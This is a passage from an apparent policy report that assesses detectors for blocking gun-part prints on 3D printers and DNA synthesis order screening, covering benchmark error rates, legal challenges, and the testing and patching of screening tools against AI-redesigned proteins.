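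The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis found little reason to doubt the June draft on Second Amendment grounds. In *Heller*, the 2008 decision that recognised an individual right to bear arms, the Supreme Court said it was not casting doubt on conditions for the commercial sale of arms, and *Bruen* left that statement in place. AB 2047 is also a step further removed, because it regulates the sale of machines that can make guns, not the sale of guns. This is a reasonable defence of a sales rule, but the analysis does not discuss whether people have a right to make their own guns, which is the right the National Rifle Association asserts.

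The committee was less sure about free speech. Requiring manufacturers to install particular software might count as compelled speech, and federal appeals courts have differed on when computer code is speech. In a 2026 case about New Jersey's ban on distributing printable gun files, a federal appeals court held that code is inherently functional, so anyone who wants First Amendment protection for it must show that it expresses something. A federal court in Florida then used this reasoning in a case about an earlier California law. Both rulings help the states because a print file consists mainly of instructions for a machine.

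Those cases concerned files for making guns, whereas a blocking mandate affects every file anyone prints, so they do not settle the matter. The committee itself called it "a new step" to put a limiting device on machines that make many things besides guns. If a court did apply the First Amendment, how much lawful printing the check blocks would probably matter, and neither state has yet set a limit on false positives.

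## Tests of software that recognises gun parts in print files

Few researchers have published tests of software that recognises guns in print files. The best scores are close to perfect, but the researchers got them by testing files they had collected themselves, not the jobs people send to their printers.

### Early tests on pistols, toys and props

One of the earliest tests came from C3PO, the 2018 project that drew pictures of an object from its G-code. Li and colleagues sorted 22 3D models into ten classes: pistols, revolvers, "special" revolvers, gun parts, toy guns, gun-like objects, a prop from a video game, a cup, a horse and a Father's Day trophy. They turned each model to many angles, which gave them 62,200 images. They then trained an image-recognition network on five-sixths of these and tested it on the rest.

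The network correctly classified up to 93.6% of the test images when it had views from all three directions, and up to 92.1% when it had only one. A second network processed the simulated print as it grew, five layers at a time, and classified the object once its confidence passed a set threshold. At the lowest threshold, it answered early but was right less than 15% of the time. At the highest, it was right 78.4% of the time, but by then the simulated print had completed, on average, about 70 of roughly 100 steps.

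Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy (93.6%), which counts all errors equally and does not show which classes the network confused. Some errors are much worse than others. A printer would still block a pistol mistaken for a revolver, but it would print a pistol mistaken for a toy and refuse to print a toy mistaken for a pistol.

The classes are also a poor guide to danger. The guns include a prop Beretta and a gun that shoots rubber bands, so even a network with a perfect score would block some harmless objects. Li and colleagues split the images at random, so the test images showed the same 22 models as the training images, only from other angles. The network's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would recognise a model it has never seen.

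Much of the same team reported a higher accuracy, 98.16%, on smaller images made from 30 models (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*). But they had first removed by hand the images that people could not recognise, and a printer screening real files could not leave out the difficult angles.

*Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing* (Pham, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler description of shape. The program measures the distances between many random pairs of points on an object's surface. A rod, for example, has many more long distances than a ball of the same volume. A neural network learns which patterns of distances match which kind of object. Its accuracy on test models rose from 30% with a collection of 100 models to 80.5% with 1,000 and 99.72% with 4,000, which shows how much these methods depend on the amount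 of data. But the two classes were firearms and knives, so the result does not show whether the program can tell a firearm from a harmless object.

### Columbia University's benchmark

Researchers at Columbia University set their detectors a narrower task but tried much harder to fool them. The forbidden items were 28 designs for a device that converts one brand of pistol into a machine gun, and the harmless items were mechanical parts from design software and scans of everyday objects. The researchers wrote programs that disguised the devices by moving the shape, altering its surface slightly or reorganising the file, while keeping the part printable. This produced about 9,200 forbidden shapes to use alongside 4,400 harmless ones. They tested the detectors on roughly 4,000 forbidden and 1,000 harmless shapes and used the rest for training.

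| Detector | What it compares | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The file's fingerprint with those of known files | 0.50 | 1 ms |
| Shape signature | The surface's natural vibrations with those of known devices | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Image classifier | Pictures of the object from many angles with patterns learned in training | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Point classifier | Points on the surface with patterns learned in training | 0.9938 | 46 ms |

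The exact hash's AUC is 0.50 because every altered device and every harmless file tied with a score of "no match", not because hashing flags files at random. Its flags are almost always correct, and it would do much better among people who download a well-known file and print it unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured how many would-be gun makers do that.

The shape signature, which records how an object's surface would vibrate, uses no neural network. The program looks for the numbers λ that satisfy

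Δφ = −λφ

where φ is a pattern of vibration over the surface and Δ, the Laplace–Beltrami operator, measures how the value at each point differs from the values just around it. Each λ corresponds to one frequency. These numbers depend on distances along the surface, so they stay the same when someone turns the object, and nearly the same when someone describes the same surface with a different set of triangles. Enlarging the object changes all the frequencies by the same factor, which a program can cancel out. The detector calculates a signature for each separate piece in the file and compares it with those of the known devices.

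The other two detectors are neural networks. The point classifier is trained to ignore which way the object faces. The image classifier, which works more like C3PO, runs its pictures through the kind of network used for ordinary photographs and combines the results into one decision.

The shape signature's AUC is 0.99999809 before rounding, which means that a harmless shape scored higher than a forbidden one in only about eight of the test set's roughly 4 million possible pairings. The point classifier's AUC also looks close to perfect, but it ranked about 25,000 pairings wrongly. The shape signature raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless models and missed 2 of the roughly 4,000 devices. Columbia University does not give counts of false alarms and misses for the two networks, but it reports that none of the disguises lowered any of the three detectors' accuracy below about 99%.

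This is good evidence that software can recognise a known design of this device after fairly simple disguises, provided the software has the complete 3D model, but much weaker evidence about other gun parts. Columbia University sees no reason to expect different results for other parts and regards covering them as largely a matter of adding data. That may be too optimistic, because far more harmless objects look like a barrel or a spring than like a part with a complicated outline. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results, because the collection of gun files is private.

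### What no false alarms in 1,000 tests can prove

A short calculation gives the 0.3% upper limit mentioned earlier for a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files. Suppose the detector's true false-positive rate is f and the testers choose n harmless files independently. It passes each file with probability 1 − f, so the chance that it passes all of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper limit, look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. A detector with any higher rate would have raised at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

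n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and with n = 1,000 it gives 0.3%.

Columbia University's test can therefore hardly distinguish a detector that meets the university's target false-positive rate of 0.01% from one that misses it badly. A detector with a rate of 0.01% would have about a 90% chance of wrongly flagging none of the 1,000 models. One with a rate of 0.1%, ten times too high, would still have a 37% chance.

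Columbia University says that it already has the data for a test 10 to 100 times larger and lacks only the computing power, because it kept the gun files on a single laptop for safety. Ten times as many harmless models would be too few to show that the detector meets the target, because even with no false alarms the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.03%, three times the target. With 100 times as many, the detector could raise up to four false alarms and still meet the target.

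The detector missed two of 4,000 devices, or 0.05%, which is half the university's target of 0.1%. But the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.16% (6.3/4,000), so the true rate could be above the target. The limit should probably be higher, because the calculation treats the 4,000 shapes as independent, when they are all versions of 28 designs. The test does not measure how well the detector would do on designs outside its catalogue. Even a perfect score on 28 completely new designs would leave an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate.

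The rule of three also assumes that the harmless test files resemble the files the detector will screen. Scans of household objects are probably easier to distinguish from gun parts than the hinges, clips and brackets that people print at home. But Columbia University's set includes mechanical parts as well as scans, which makes it more realistic than scans alone.

### Harmless lookalikes, and whether shape reveals use

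In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that turn a photograph into a 3D model, and deliberately included harmless lookalikes when they tested detectors. They collected 500 dangerous shapes that these systems had produced, 800 ordinary objects and 200 lookalikes, such as toy guns and decorative necklaces that resemble knuckledusters.

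The best detector overall used shape features learned by a system that generates 3D models. It correctly classified more than 85% of the whole collection but only 67.3% of the lookalikes, wrongly flagging the rest. The distance statistic that Pham and colleagues had used correctly classified 87.6% of the lookalikes. Liu and colleagues concluded that geometry alone is not enough in ambiguous cases and suggested giving detectors information about what an object is for.

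These rates are not directly comparable with Columbia University's because these detectors had to recognise many kinds of weapon. Columbia's detectors look for a few known designs, so they might raise fewer false alarms on harmless objects that resemble those designs. But nobody has published a test of them on 200 or 1,000 objects chosen because they look like the conversion device, so their record of no false alarms applies only to easier objects.

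Weinberg's main objection is that a part's shape does not reveal its use. In the strictest sense, no benchmark could refute this, because a program that examines only shape must classify two identical objects the same way, whatever their owners plan to do with them. Columbia's detectors avoid the problem by looking only for known designs, which works as long as few harmless objects have almost the same shape.

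Cody Wilson, who designed an early printed pistol called the Liberator, told Vice that software would have to list each exact part, or else become annoying as "everything starts looking like a gun". The pistol has more than 17 parts, and most of them, such as the springs and the grip, do not look like guns by themselves. Supporters could reply that a detector could stop the printer from producing the complete weapon by reliably blocking one part that the gun cannot work without. That part would need a distinctive shape, and someone would have to show that each type of gun has such a part.

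Weinberg also argues that comparing files with a list is fragile, because a small change that doesn't affect how a part works can prevent a match. Exact hashing does have this weakness, but in the Columbia benchmark, which covers only one device, the shape signature recognised nearly all the disguised copies. The benchmark doesn't test parts designed from scratch, and Columbia University considers designing a new part the most likely way for people to evade the software.

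Weinberg's objection that printers lack the computing power is stronger. Li and colleagues built a prototype of a detector for the printer itself, but they ran it on a separate computer board with a graphics processor. A manufacturer could add similar hardware, though the cost would matter for a printer that sells for a few hundred dollars. Weinberg compares requiring such chips to requiring jet engines on all bikes, which seems exaggerated for a part that a research team could buy in 2018. None of these tests covers Weinberg's remaining objection, that owners can remove the check.

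### Commercial detectors

Companies have announced several gun detectors, but none appears to have independently measured error rates. An early program, described by Fox News, scanned each 3D file when the user opened it and compared its features with those of a firearm. If enough features matched, the user could neither view nor print the model. The maker of an early detector admitted to Vice that determined hackers would probably break it, but planned to offer it as an optional extra and doubted that anyone would bother to break an optional feature. An optional detector might suit a school or a parent, but it would not stop a buyer who wants to print a gun, because that buyer could decline it.

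In November 2024 3DPrinterOS, an online service for managing large groups of printers, announced that it would develop a detector with Montclair State University. According to Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* (2024), the partners said little about how it would work beyond recognising "unique design signatures". Fabbaloo's editor thought that catching 90% of gun parts would probably be pretty good, but wanted no false positives. Any detector that judges by resemblance will probably flag some harmless parts.

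Print&Go, a small Spanish company, sells a more ambitious product called 3D GUN'T. Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection* reports that it compares files with a library of known firearms and also uses AI to judge whether a file looks like a gun. The company says the program can run in a printer's firmware without an internet connection, which EFF considers impossible for many printers. It can also use the printer's camera and pass personal data to the authorities. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg cited the product in a March 2025 letter asking the printer maker Creality to adopt such tools. Bragg's interest shows that prosecutors take the product seriously, but not how well it works. A program that looks for anything gun-shaped may well block props and toys.

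Physna's claim that its shape search is ready for this task also lacks published error rates. Lieb quotes Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, who compares the idea to a phone app that identifies trees or flowers from a photo. The comparison explains the method well, but errors matter far more in a gun detector than in a flower app, because a false match stops the print.

Printago, whose software manages printers for small businesses, says it will not scan its customers' files for guns. It expects a detector to flag costume props, toys, and the swords and cannons in tabletop games, and warns that each false alarm would delay production and could make a business miss a deadline. This is a prediction, and Printago would lose customers if it were right, but the toy guns in the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggest that the worry about toys and props is reasonable.

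### Human review at Thingiverse

Thingiverse, a large website for sharing 3D models, has long banned designs for working firearms and now uses AI to scan new uploads for them. A company representative told Tom's Hardware that the software will only flag suspicious files and that "a human will always be the one to decide" on removal. ABC News (2025) reported in July that Bragg had thanked the site for agreeing to work with prosecutors on printed weapons.

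The site needs human reviewers because its rules depend on what an object is for. It bans working guns, critical gun parts and accessories that make a gun more lethal, but allows costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas. The models in the smaller-image dataset from 2018 came from Thingiverse, and its pistol class included the prop Beretta. A network that labelled the prop a pistol would match the researchers' label but flag an object the site allows. A reviewer can presumably settle many such cases by reading the title and description, which a detector limited to geometry does not use.

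Human reviewers can correct false alarms, but they do not see the gun designs that the software fails to flag. Thingiverse gave Tom's Hardware no figures for how many uploads the software flags, how many of those the reviewers clear or how many banned designs remain on the site, so outsiders cannot tell how well the software and reviewers work together.

The arrangement suits a website because its users have already chosen to publish their designs and can usually wait for a decision. A home printer would have to hold the job until a reviewer was free, and its owner would have to let a stranger examine a private design.

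## Screening of orders at DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders themselves and can have an expert review a doubtful one before anything ships. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) points out that legitimate research often needs sequences derived from dangerous pathogens. This is the main difficulty for the companies, so they check the customer as well as the sequence.

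An order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units, called bases, that carry the information in DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually contains the instructions for building a protein. The cell reads the gene three bases at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Most amino acids have more than one triplet, so different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Screening software therefore usually compares the encoded proteins as well as the DNA.

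### From order to shipment

Some American companies began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which wrote a common protocol and had grown to 34 members by late 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the protocol works.

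Suppose a university laboratory wants to develop a vaccine and orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The company records the customer's institution, address and contact details and checks the customer's name against government lists of restricted buyers. Its software then compares the sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public collection, such as GenBank, the US archive of published DNA sequences. DNA has two strands, and a cell could start reading each at any of three positions, so the software also translates the order into six possible amino acid sequences and compares those with known proteins.

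In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended a rule called "best match" for deciding what to flag. The software finds the known sequence that most resembles the order and flags the order if that sequence comes from a regulated organism and no unregulated organism matches equally well. In symbols, it flags an order x if

max s(x, r) > max s(x, u)

where s measures similarity, r ranges over sequences from regulated organisms and u over sequences from all others. An ordinary blocklist asks only whether an item is close enough to something forbidden. Best match also asks whether the item is at least as close to something harmless.

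If the software raises no flag and nothing about the customer looks suspicious, the company makes the DNA and ships it. If the software flags the order, an expert examines the match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. The vaccine laboratory's match is real, so the company asks what the gene is for and verifies that the laboratory does this kind of work. Consortium members promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. When a company cannot resolve its doubts, HHS advises it to contact the FBI.

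*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) describes screening systems as "rule-out tests", meant to confirm that an order poses no risk. Companies therefore investigate flagged orders, and a false alarm usually takes up staff time and delays the customer's order.

### The early dispute over human review

The cost of expert review was a problem from the start. In 2008 a group of German companies, the International Association Synthetic Biology, drafted a code of conduct under which software would compare each order with GenBank and experts would determine the closest match. Many suppliers already worked this way. But the price of synthetic DNA was falling, so each order brought in less money to pay for an expert.

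In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the experts with software that would compare orders only with a preselected list of concerning sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. The automated method was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and critics considered it weaker than what many firms were already doing. *Nature* called the disagreement a "standards war". The two companies withdrew the proposal by September and then helped to found the IGSC, whose protocol kept the human reviewers.

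The critics had a good case. A company that compares an order only with a list of dangerous sequences can find that the order resembles one of them, but not that it resembles a harmless sequence more closely. Without the wider comparison or an expert, the company would have to refuse or investigate customers over meaningless resemblances.

The companies that wanted automation were right about the cost problem, though. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of short DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper and expert staff did not. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking that customers are legitimate on orders longer than 200 bases. Companies also differ in what they can afford. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and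 colleagues, 2024) contrasts large suppliers that make vast numbers of short pieces at low margins with small ones that make a few valuable pieces for a few customers.

SecureDNA, a free system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, is a newer attempt to automate screening fully while keeping false alarms low. It encrypts both the order and the database of dangerous sequences before comparing them, which keeps the customer's design private and stops anyone from using the database as a catalogue.

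### Why harmless sequences raise flags

The most important benign lookalikes in DNA screening are genes from harmless relatives of dangerous organisms. These relatives inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor, so a harmless bacterium can carry long stretches of DNA almost identical to a dangerous one's. For example, *E. coli* K-12, a common laboratory strain, has close relatives that cause severe food poisoning. Much of the DNA they share is for routine functions such as breaking down nutrients.

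Dangerous organisms also have harmless genes of their own, such as the "housekeeping" genes that every bacterium needs to copy its DNA and run its metabolism. A rule that flags anything unique to a regulated organism will flag some of these too. A US framework of September 2024 was meant to avoid this by covering only those genes from regulated organisms that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The government rescinded the framework in May 2025.

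Judging genes by function is also difficult. Wheeler and colleagues note that the genes a pathogen needs to cause disease overlap considerably with those a harmless microbe needs to live in close contact with a host, such as genes for sticking to the host's cells.

### How short a sequence to check

Short sequences can also match by accident. Two random bases match a quarter of the time, so the probability that n pairs of random bases all match is (1/4)ⁿ. For 50 pairs this is about one in 10³⁰, so an exact match of that length is practically never a coincidence. But software meant to recognise altered copies has to accept imperfect matches, which occur by chance much more often.

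Suppose the software accepts any alignment in which at least 60% of the bases agree. At each position in the database, the probability of an accidental match is

P = Σ C(n, k) · (1/4)ᵏ · (3/4)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n bases agree, and the sum runs from k = 0.6n to k = n. For 50 bases, P is about 1.6 in 10 million, so a database with a billion positions would produce about 160 accidental matches for every stretch checked. For 200 bases, P is about one in 10²⁵, and there would be none. The 60% and the billion are invented for illustration, and real DNA is not random. But the calculation shows why a company that checks shorter stretches must either demand closer matches or accept more false hits.

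The minimum length is therefore a compromise between coverage and false hits. In 2006, companies reportedly did not screen pieces shorter than about 100 bases because of false hits. HHS's 2009 draft proposed 200 bases, which some commenters considered too short and others arbitrary. HHS agreed that the number was arbitrary. Its final guidance asked companies to screen double-stranded orders of every length, but the software had to find only concerning stretches of 200 bases or more.

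By 2020 most people who commented on the rule wanted a length of 40 to 50 bases, and HHS adopted 50 in 2023. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the US policy of November 2026 sets the same length for suppliers to federally funded buyers. A stretch of 50 bases encodes only 16 complete amino acids, compared with 66 for a stretch of 200, so the software has much less information for distinguishing a dangerous gene from a harmless relative.

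*A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) varied the settings of one screening tool. The required degree of similarity had the largest effect on the number of flags, followed by the minimum length. When the definition of concern was widened to include harmful sequences that do not match regulated organisms, the tool flagged 4.5 times as many sequences in the study's data set.

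### The NIST comparison

*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on error rates. The researchers gave six screening tools the same 999 DNA fragments, each 200 bases long. They took 499 from genes linked to disease in regulated bacteria and viruses, choosing stretches they found only in regulated organisms. The other 500 came from five harmless bacteria and five viruses that infect only bacteria. NIST shuffled the fragments and replaced their names with numbers. Four developers then ran their own tools and sent back the results, and NIST ran the other two.

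Each of the six tools caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the fragments correctly. All six agreed with NIST's label on 923 of the 999 fragments, and a majority vote would have classified all 999 correctly. Laird and colleagues published the results without saying which came from which tool.

| Tool | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
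|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 98.3% |
| C | 2.2% | 0.4% | 98.7% |
| D | 3.3% | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| E | 0.6% | 4.8% | 97.3% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Tools B and D have almost the same accuracy but would suit different companies. Tool B raised no false alarms but missed 17 sequences of concern, while tool D missed one and wrongly flagged about 17 harmless fragments. Tools A and F did well on both measures, so a company does not always have to give up one for the other. Tool B's true false-positive rate may not be zero, because by the rule of three, a tool that raises no false alarms on 500 harmless fragments could still have a rate of 0.6%.

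The false alarms were concentrated among fragments from close relatives of pathogens. Of the 500 harmless fragments, 33 set off at least one tool, and 17 of these came from *E. coli* K-12, which had supplied only 50 fragments. That is about a third of the K-12 fragments, compared with fewer than 4% of the other 450. If NIST had drawn all its harmless fragments from close relatives of pathogens, the false-positive rates would probably have been several times higher.

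Tool developers are among the co-authors, which would be more concerning if they had known the labels in advance. The choice of fragments affects the results more than their involvement does. NIST wanted clear cases, so the scores measure how well the tools perform when experts mostly agree on the answer.

### Why the tools disagreed

When a tool disagreed with NIST, it was usually the only one to do so. Laird and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to differences in how developers define a sequence of concern or set up their search.

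Some differences concerned whether to compare DNA or proteins. Two of the fragments had DNA sequences found only in regulated viruses, but they encoded stretches of protein that also occurred in unregulated relatives. Two tools cleared each of these fragments, which NIST counted as a miss. HHS's guidance exempts sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms, but it does not specify whether the match has to be in the DNA or the protein, so either flagging or clearing these fragments is defensible.

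Other disagreements were about what a gene does. One tool cleared a fragment because it belonged to a housekeeping gene. NIST had labelled the fragment a sequence of concern because a database of disease-related genes listed the gene as a metabolic factor in virulence. Experiments had linked the gene to the bacterium's ability to survive the host's defences, but similar genes do essential metabolic work in many bacteria that cause no disease. Disabling a gene can weaken a pathogen even if that gene isn't what makes the pathogen dangerous.

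The databases also differed. NIST checked whether its fragments were unique by comparing them with about 62,000 complete genomes, whereas some tools also searched incomplete ones. One tool cleared a fragment after finding the same sequence in four bacteria that the database listed as unclassified, and therefore unregulated. A different classification system assigns those four bacteria to a regulated species, which would make NIST's label correct.

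A short minimum length can cause false alarms. In one case, a tool flagged a fragment of a harmless virus because a 63-base stretch of it, once translated into amino acids, resembled part of a regulated virus. With a 200-base minimum, the tool would not have flagged this resemblance.

Agreement on definitions can remove many errors. NIST also ran the test on an older version of one of the tools, from before its developer joined meetings to align the databases. That version misclassified at least 138 fragments that all six current tools got right, and most of the additional errors appear to have been false alarms. After the developer aligned its database with the others, the tool performed about as well as the other tools.

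### From the test set to real orders

Half of NIST's fragments were sequences of concern, so that the researchers could measure misses without checking an enormous number of harmless sequences. Laird and colleagues write that the software typically flags less than 5% of sequences in real orders. If some of those flags are false, the share that is actually of concern must be even smaller.

The difference has a large effect on precision. On the test set, about 97% of tool D's flags were correct. Suppose instead that one ordered sequence in 1,000 is of concern and the error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 sequences, tool D would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 3,300, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. Tool F would wrongly flag about 200, and a third of its flags would be correct. The actual error rates could be higher or lower than in the test, because customers order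 many sequences that the test set did not include, such as human and plant genes.

Almost every customer whose order is correctly flagged appears to be a legitimate researcher. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told reporters that flags for concerning proteins are "an incredibly rare thing" and that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious ones, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025). Better sequence software could not tell a vaccine developer from an attacker if both ordered the same gene, so only a check on the customer can distinguish them.

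Laird and colleagues propose that a supplier should pass NIST's test if it catches at least 95% of the sequences of concern and classifies at least 75% of all sequences correctly. The second requirement is very lenient. On a test with 200 sequences of each kind, a supplier that caught all the concerning ones could wrongly flag 100 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Laird and colleagues give more weight to misses because a missed sequence goes into production without anyone verifying the customer. They recognise that false alarms can also weaken security, since tired reviewers may approve a real threat. A regulator can probably set a low standard for false alarms here because the supplier pays for each one and so has a reason to reduce them. With a gun-blocking printer, most of that expense would fall on the printer's owner instead of its maker.

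Companies can run the same screening tool with different settings, and they still have to act on what it flags, so a tool's score does not show how well a company screens. Epstein and colleagues report that 36 of 38 companies in a 2024 purchasing test were willing to supply DNA that the testers considered dangerous. The IGSC replied that the study was misleading because the companies knew the orders were affiliated with prominent MIT laboratories, and because its members had screened the orders correctly.

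### The consortium's test set

An earlier test by an IGSC working group covered less clear-cut cases. Wheeler and colleagues ran four tools on sequences from a group of livestock viruses, a disease-causing bacterium and a group of disease-causing fungi, all regulated. They sorted the results into "flag", "no flag" and "optional flag". "Optional flag" was for sequences unique to a regulated organism that no tool could either link to disease or confidently clear. If one tool flagged a sequence and another cleared it, the group discussed it and labelled it "undetermined" if the discussion did not settle the question.

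| Organisms | Tools gave consistent answers | What they mostly agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock viruses | All sequences | Flagging 99.87% of them |
| Bacterium | 88.9% | A mixture, with more than a third "optional flag" |
| Fungi | 98.4% | "Optional flag" for nearly five-sixths |

The tools agreed almost as often on the fungal sequences as on the viral ones, but for about 8,000 of the 10,000 fungal sequences, they agreed only that there was no good reason to flag or clear them. Viruses are easier to screen because they have few genes, and most of those help the virus infect its host. Fungi have thousands of genes, and biologists do not know what many of them do.

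This test used only sequences from regulated organisms, so it doesn't measure how often harmless sequences are falsely flagged. Wheeler and colleagues estimate that investigating a sequence manually can take several hours and requires knowledge of microbiology, biochemistry and toxicology. If a cautious company investigated all the uncertain fungal sequences at three hours each, the work would take about 24,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time expert.

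The developers dealt with this uncertainty in opposite ways. Some tools flagged a sequence unless there was evidence that it was harmless, which Wheeler and colleagues call "guilty until proven innocent". Others flagged it only if it most resembled a regulated pathogen and they could not confidently clear it. The regulations do not specify what to do with a gene whose function is unknown, so neither approach is simply a mistake. Companies can ask the government to classify individual sequences for export, but they have no system for sharing the answers, so two companies may pay for the same investigation. Wheeler and colleagues suggest using past decisions to help settle later cases, which would reduce the cost of human review while keeping the reviewers.

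### Proteins redesigned with AI

Both test sets consist of sequences found in nature or recorded in public databases. AI tools for designing proteins can now produce sequences that are found in neither nature nor the databases. A redesigned protein may have a very different amino acid sequence from the natural one but fold into a similar shape, so it might do the same thing. Software that looks for similar sequences could miss it.

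*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DNA screening tools could detect harmful proteins redesigned with AI. In this Microsoft-led study, called the Paraphrase Project, the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on computers and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, but some tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions.

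The developers then improved their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the final versions of the tools detected on average 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to keep their function. An individual tool may perform below that average, and a company that uses only one tool gets that tool's detection rate. Looking for more distant resemblances may also cause more false alarms on harmless related sequences, which a detection rate does not measure.

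The researchers kept the weakness confidential while they fixed it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that they copied computer security researchers, who keep a newly discovered flaw secret until a repair is available. They worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, and published in October 2025 only after suppliers had widely adopted the patches. The central banks had hoped to keep their banknote detectors secret indefinitely, but temporary secrecy was enough here because the DNA companies run the software themselves and could install the repair before outsiders learned of the problem.

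Even after publication, the team withheld the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, and explain who they are and what they intend to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and the riskier material has tighter restrictions. These limits make it harder for outsiders to check the results, but publishing the variants that escaped detection would have helped the people the screening is meant to stop.

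The main uncertainty is whether the variants would have worked, because the team made no proteins and used computer predictions to judge which variants were most likely to keep their function. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) investigated this in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They found that a redesigned protein could lose its activity even if its predicted structure was similar to the original's. They concluded that the AI systems could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening.

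This suggests that the original weakness was less dangerous than the number of undetected variants implied, but it doesn't show that all of them would have failed. The finding may also be out of date. A revised version of the laboratory study limits the conclusion to design models in common use when the work began in early 2024, and protein design has advanced since then.

The Paraphrase team has also tested four of the patched tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) reports that two of the tools robustly detected pieces as short as 50 bases without further changes, and that upgrades improved the other two. The team still considers it urgent to develop methods that do not depend on comparing sequences. Such methods would have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, and the fungal sequences in the consortium's test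 show that biologists often cannot yet do this even for natural genes.

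## DNA synthesisers in the user's own laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine in the user's own laboratory that builds DNA from a sequence the user enters. It uses up reagents, the chemicals from which it makes the DNA, so the laboratory has to keep buying them. *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026), a company news item in the trade publication Labmate Online, reports that one current model, DNA Script's SYNTAX, makes short single strands called oligonucleotides within hours. DNA Script is now selling it through distributors in Latin America, Japan and South Korea, where laboratories are far from the big suppliers in Europe and the United States.

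Joining short strands of DNA into a gene takes further work and skill, but that barrier gives less protection than it used to. Monrad, Janika and Tessa of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new techniques for assembling genomes from short strands.

When a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a company, the company can read the sequence, ask what it is for and refuse to ship it. If the laboratory buys a benchtop synthesiser instead, the manufacturer deals with the laboratory only once, at the sale, and nobody outside the laboratory needs to see what the machine makes afterwards. The synthesiser is therefore an owner-controlled device, like a home 3D printer, but its owner is more likely to be a university or a company and has more to lose by breaking the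 rules.

Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed licensing synthesis instruments and reagents as well as screening orders. A 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, MIT and a Washington think tank listed owners of benchtop machines among three groups that policy could address. The US health department's 2023 guidance recommends that manufacturers identify sequences of concern before the machine makes them and verify that their customers are legitimate, according to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office.

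### Ways to control the machine

Screening over a network is the control closest to what DNA companies do. The machine sends each sequence to its manufacturer or to a separate screening service, and starts only when it receives approval. The service has the same advantages as a DNA company's own server, and can detect when one laboratory repeatedly submits sequences that it has to refuse. However, unpublished designs have to leave the building, although encryption of the kind SecureDNA uses can hide them from the service. The laboratory also can't make anything when the connection is down.

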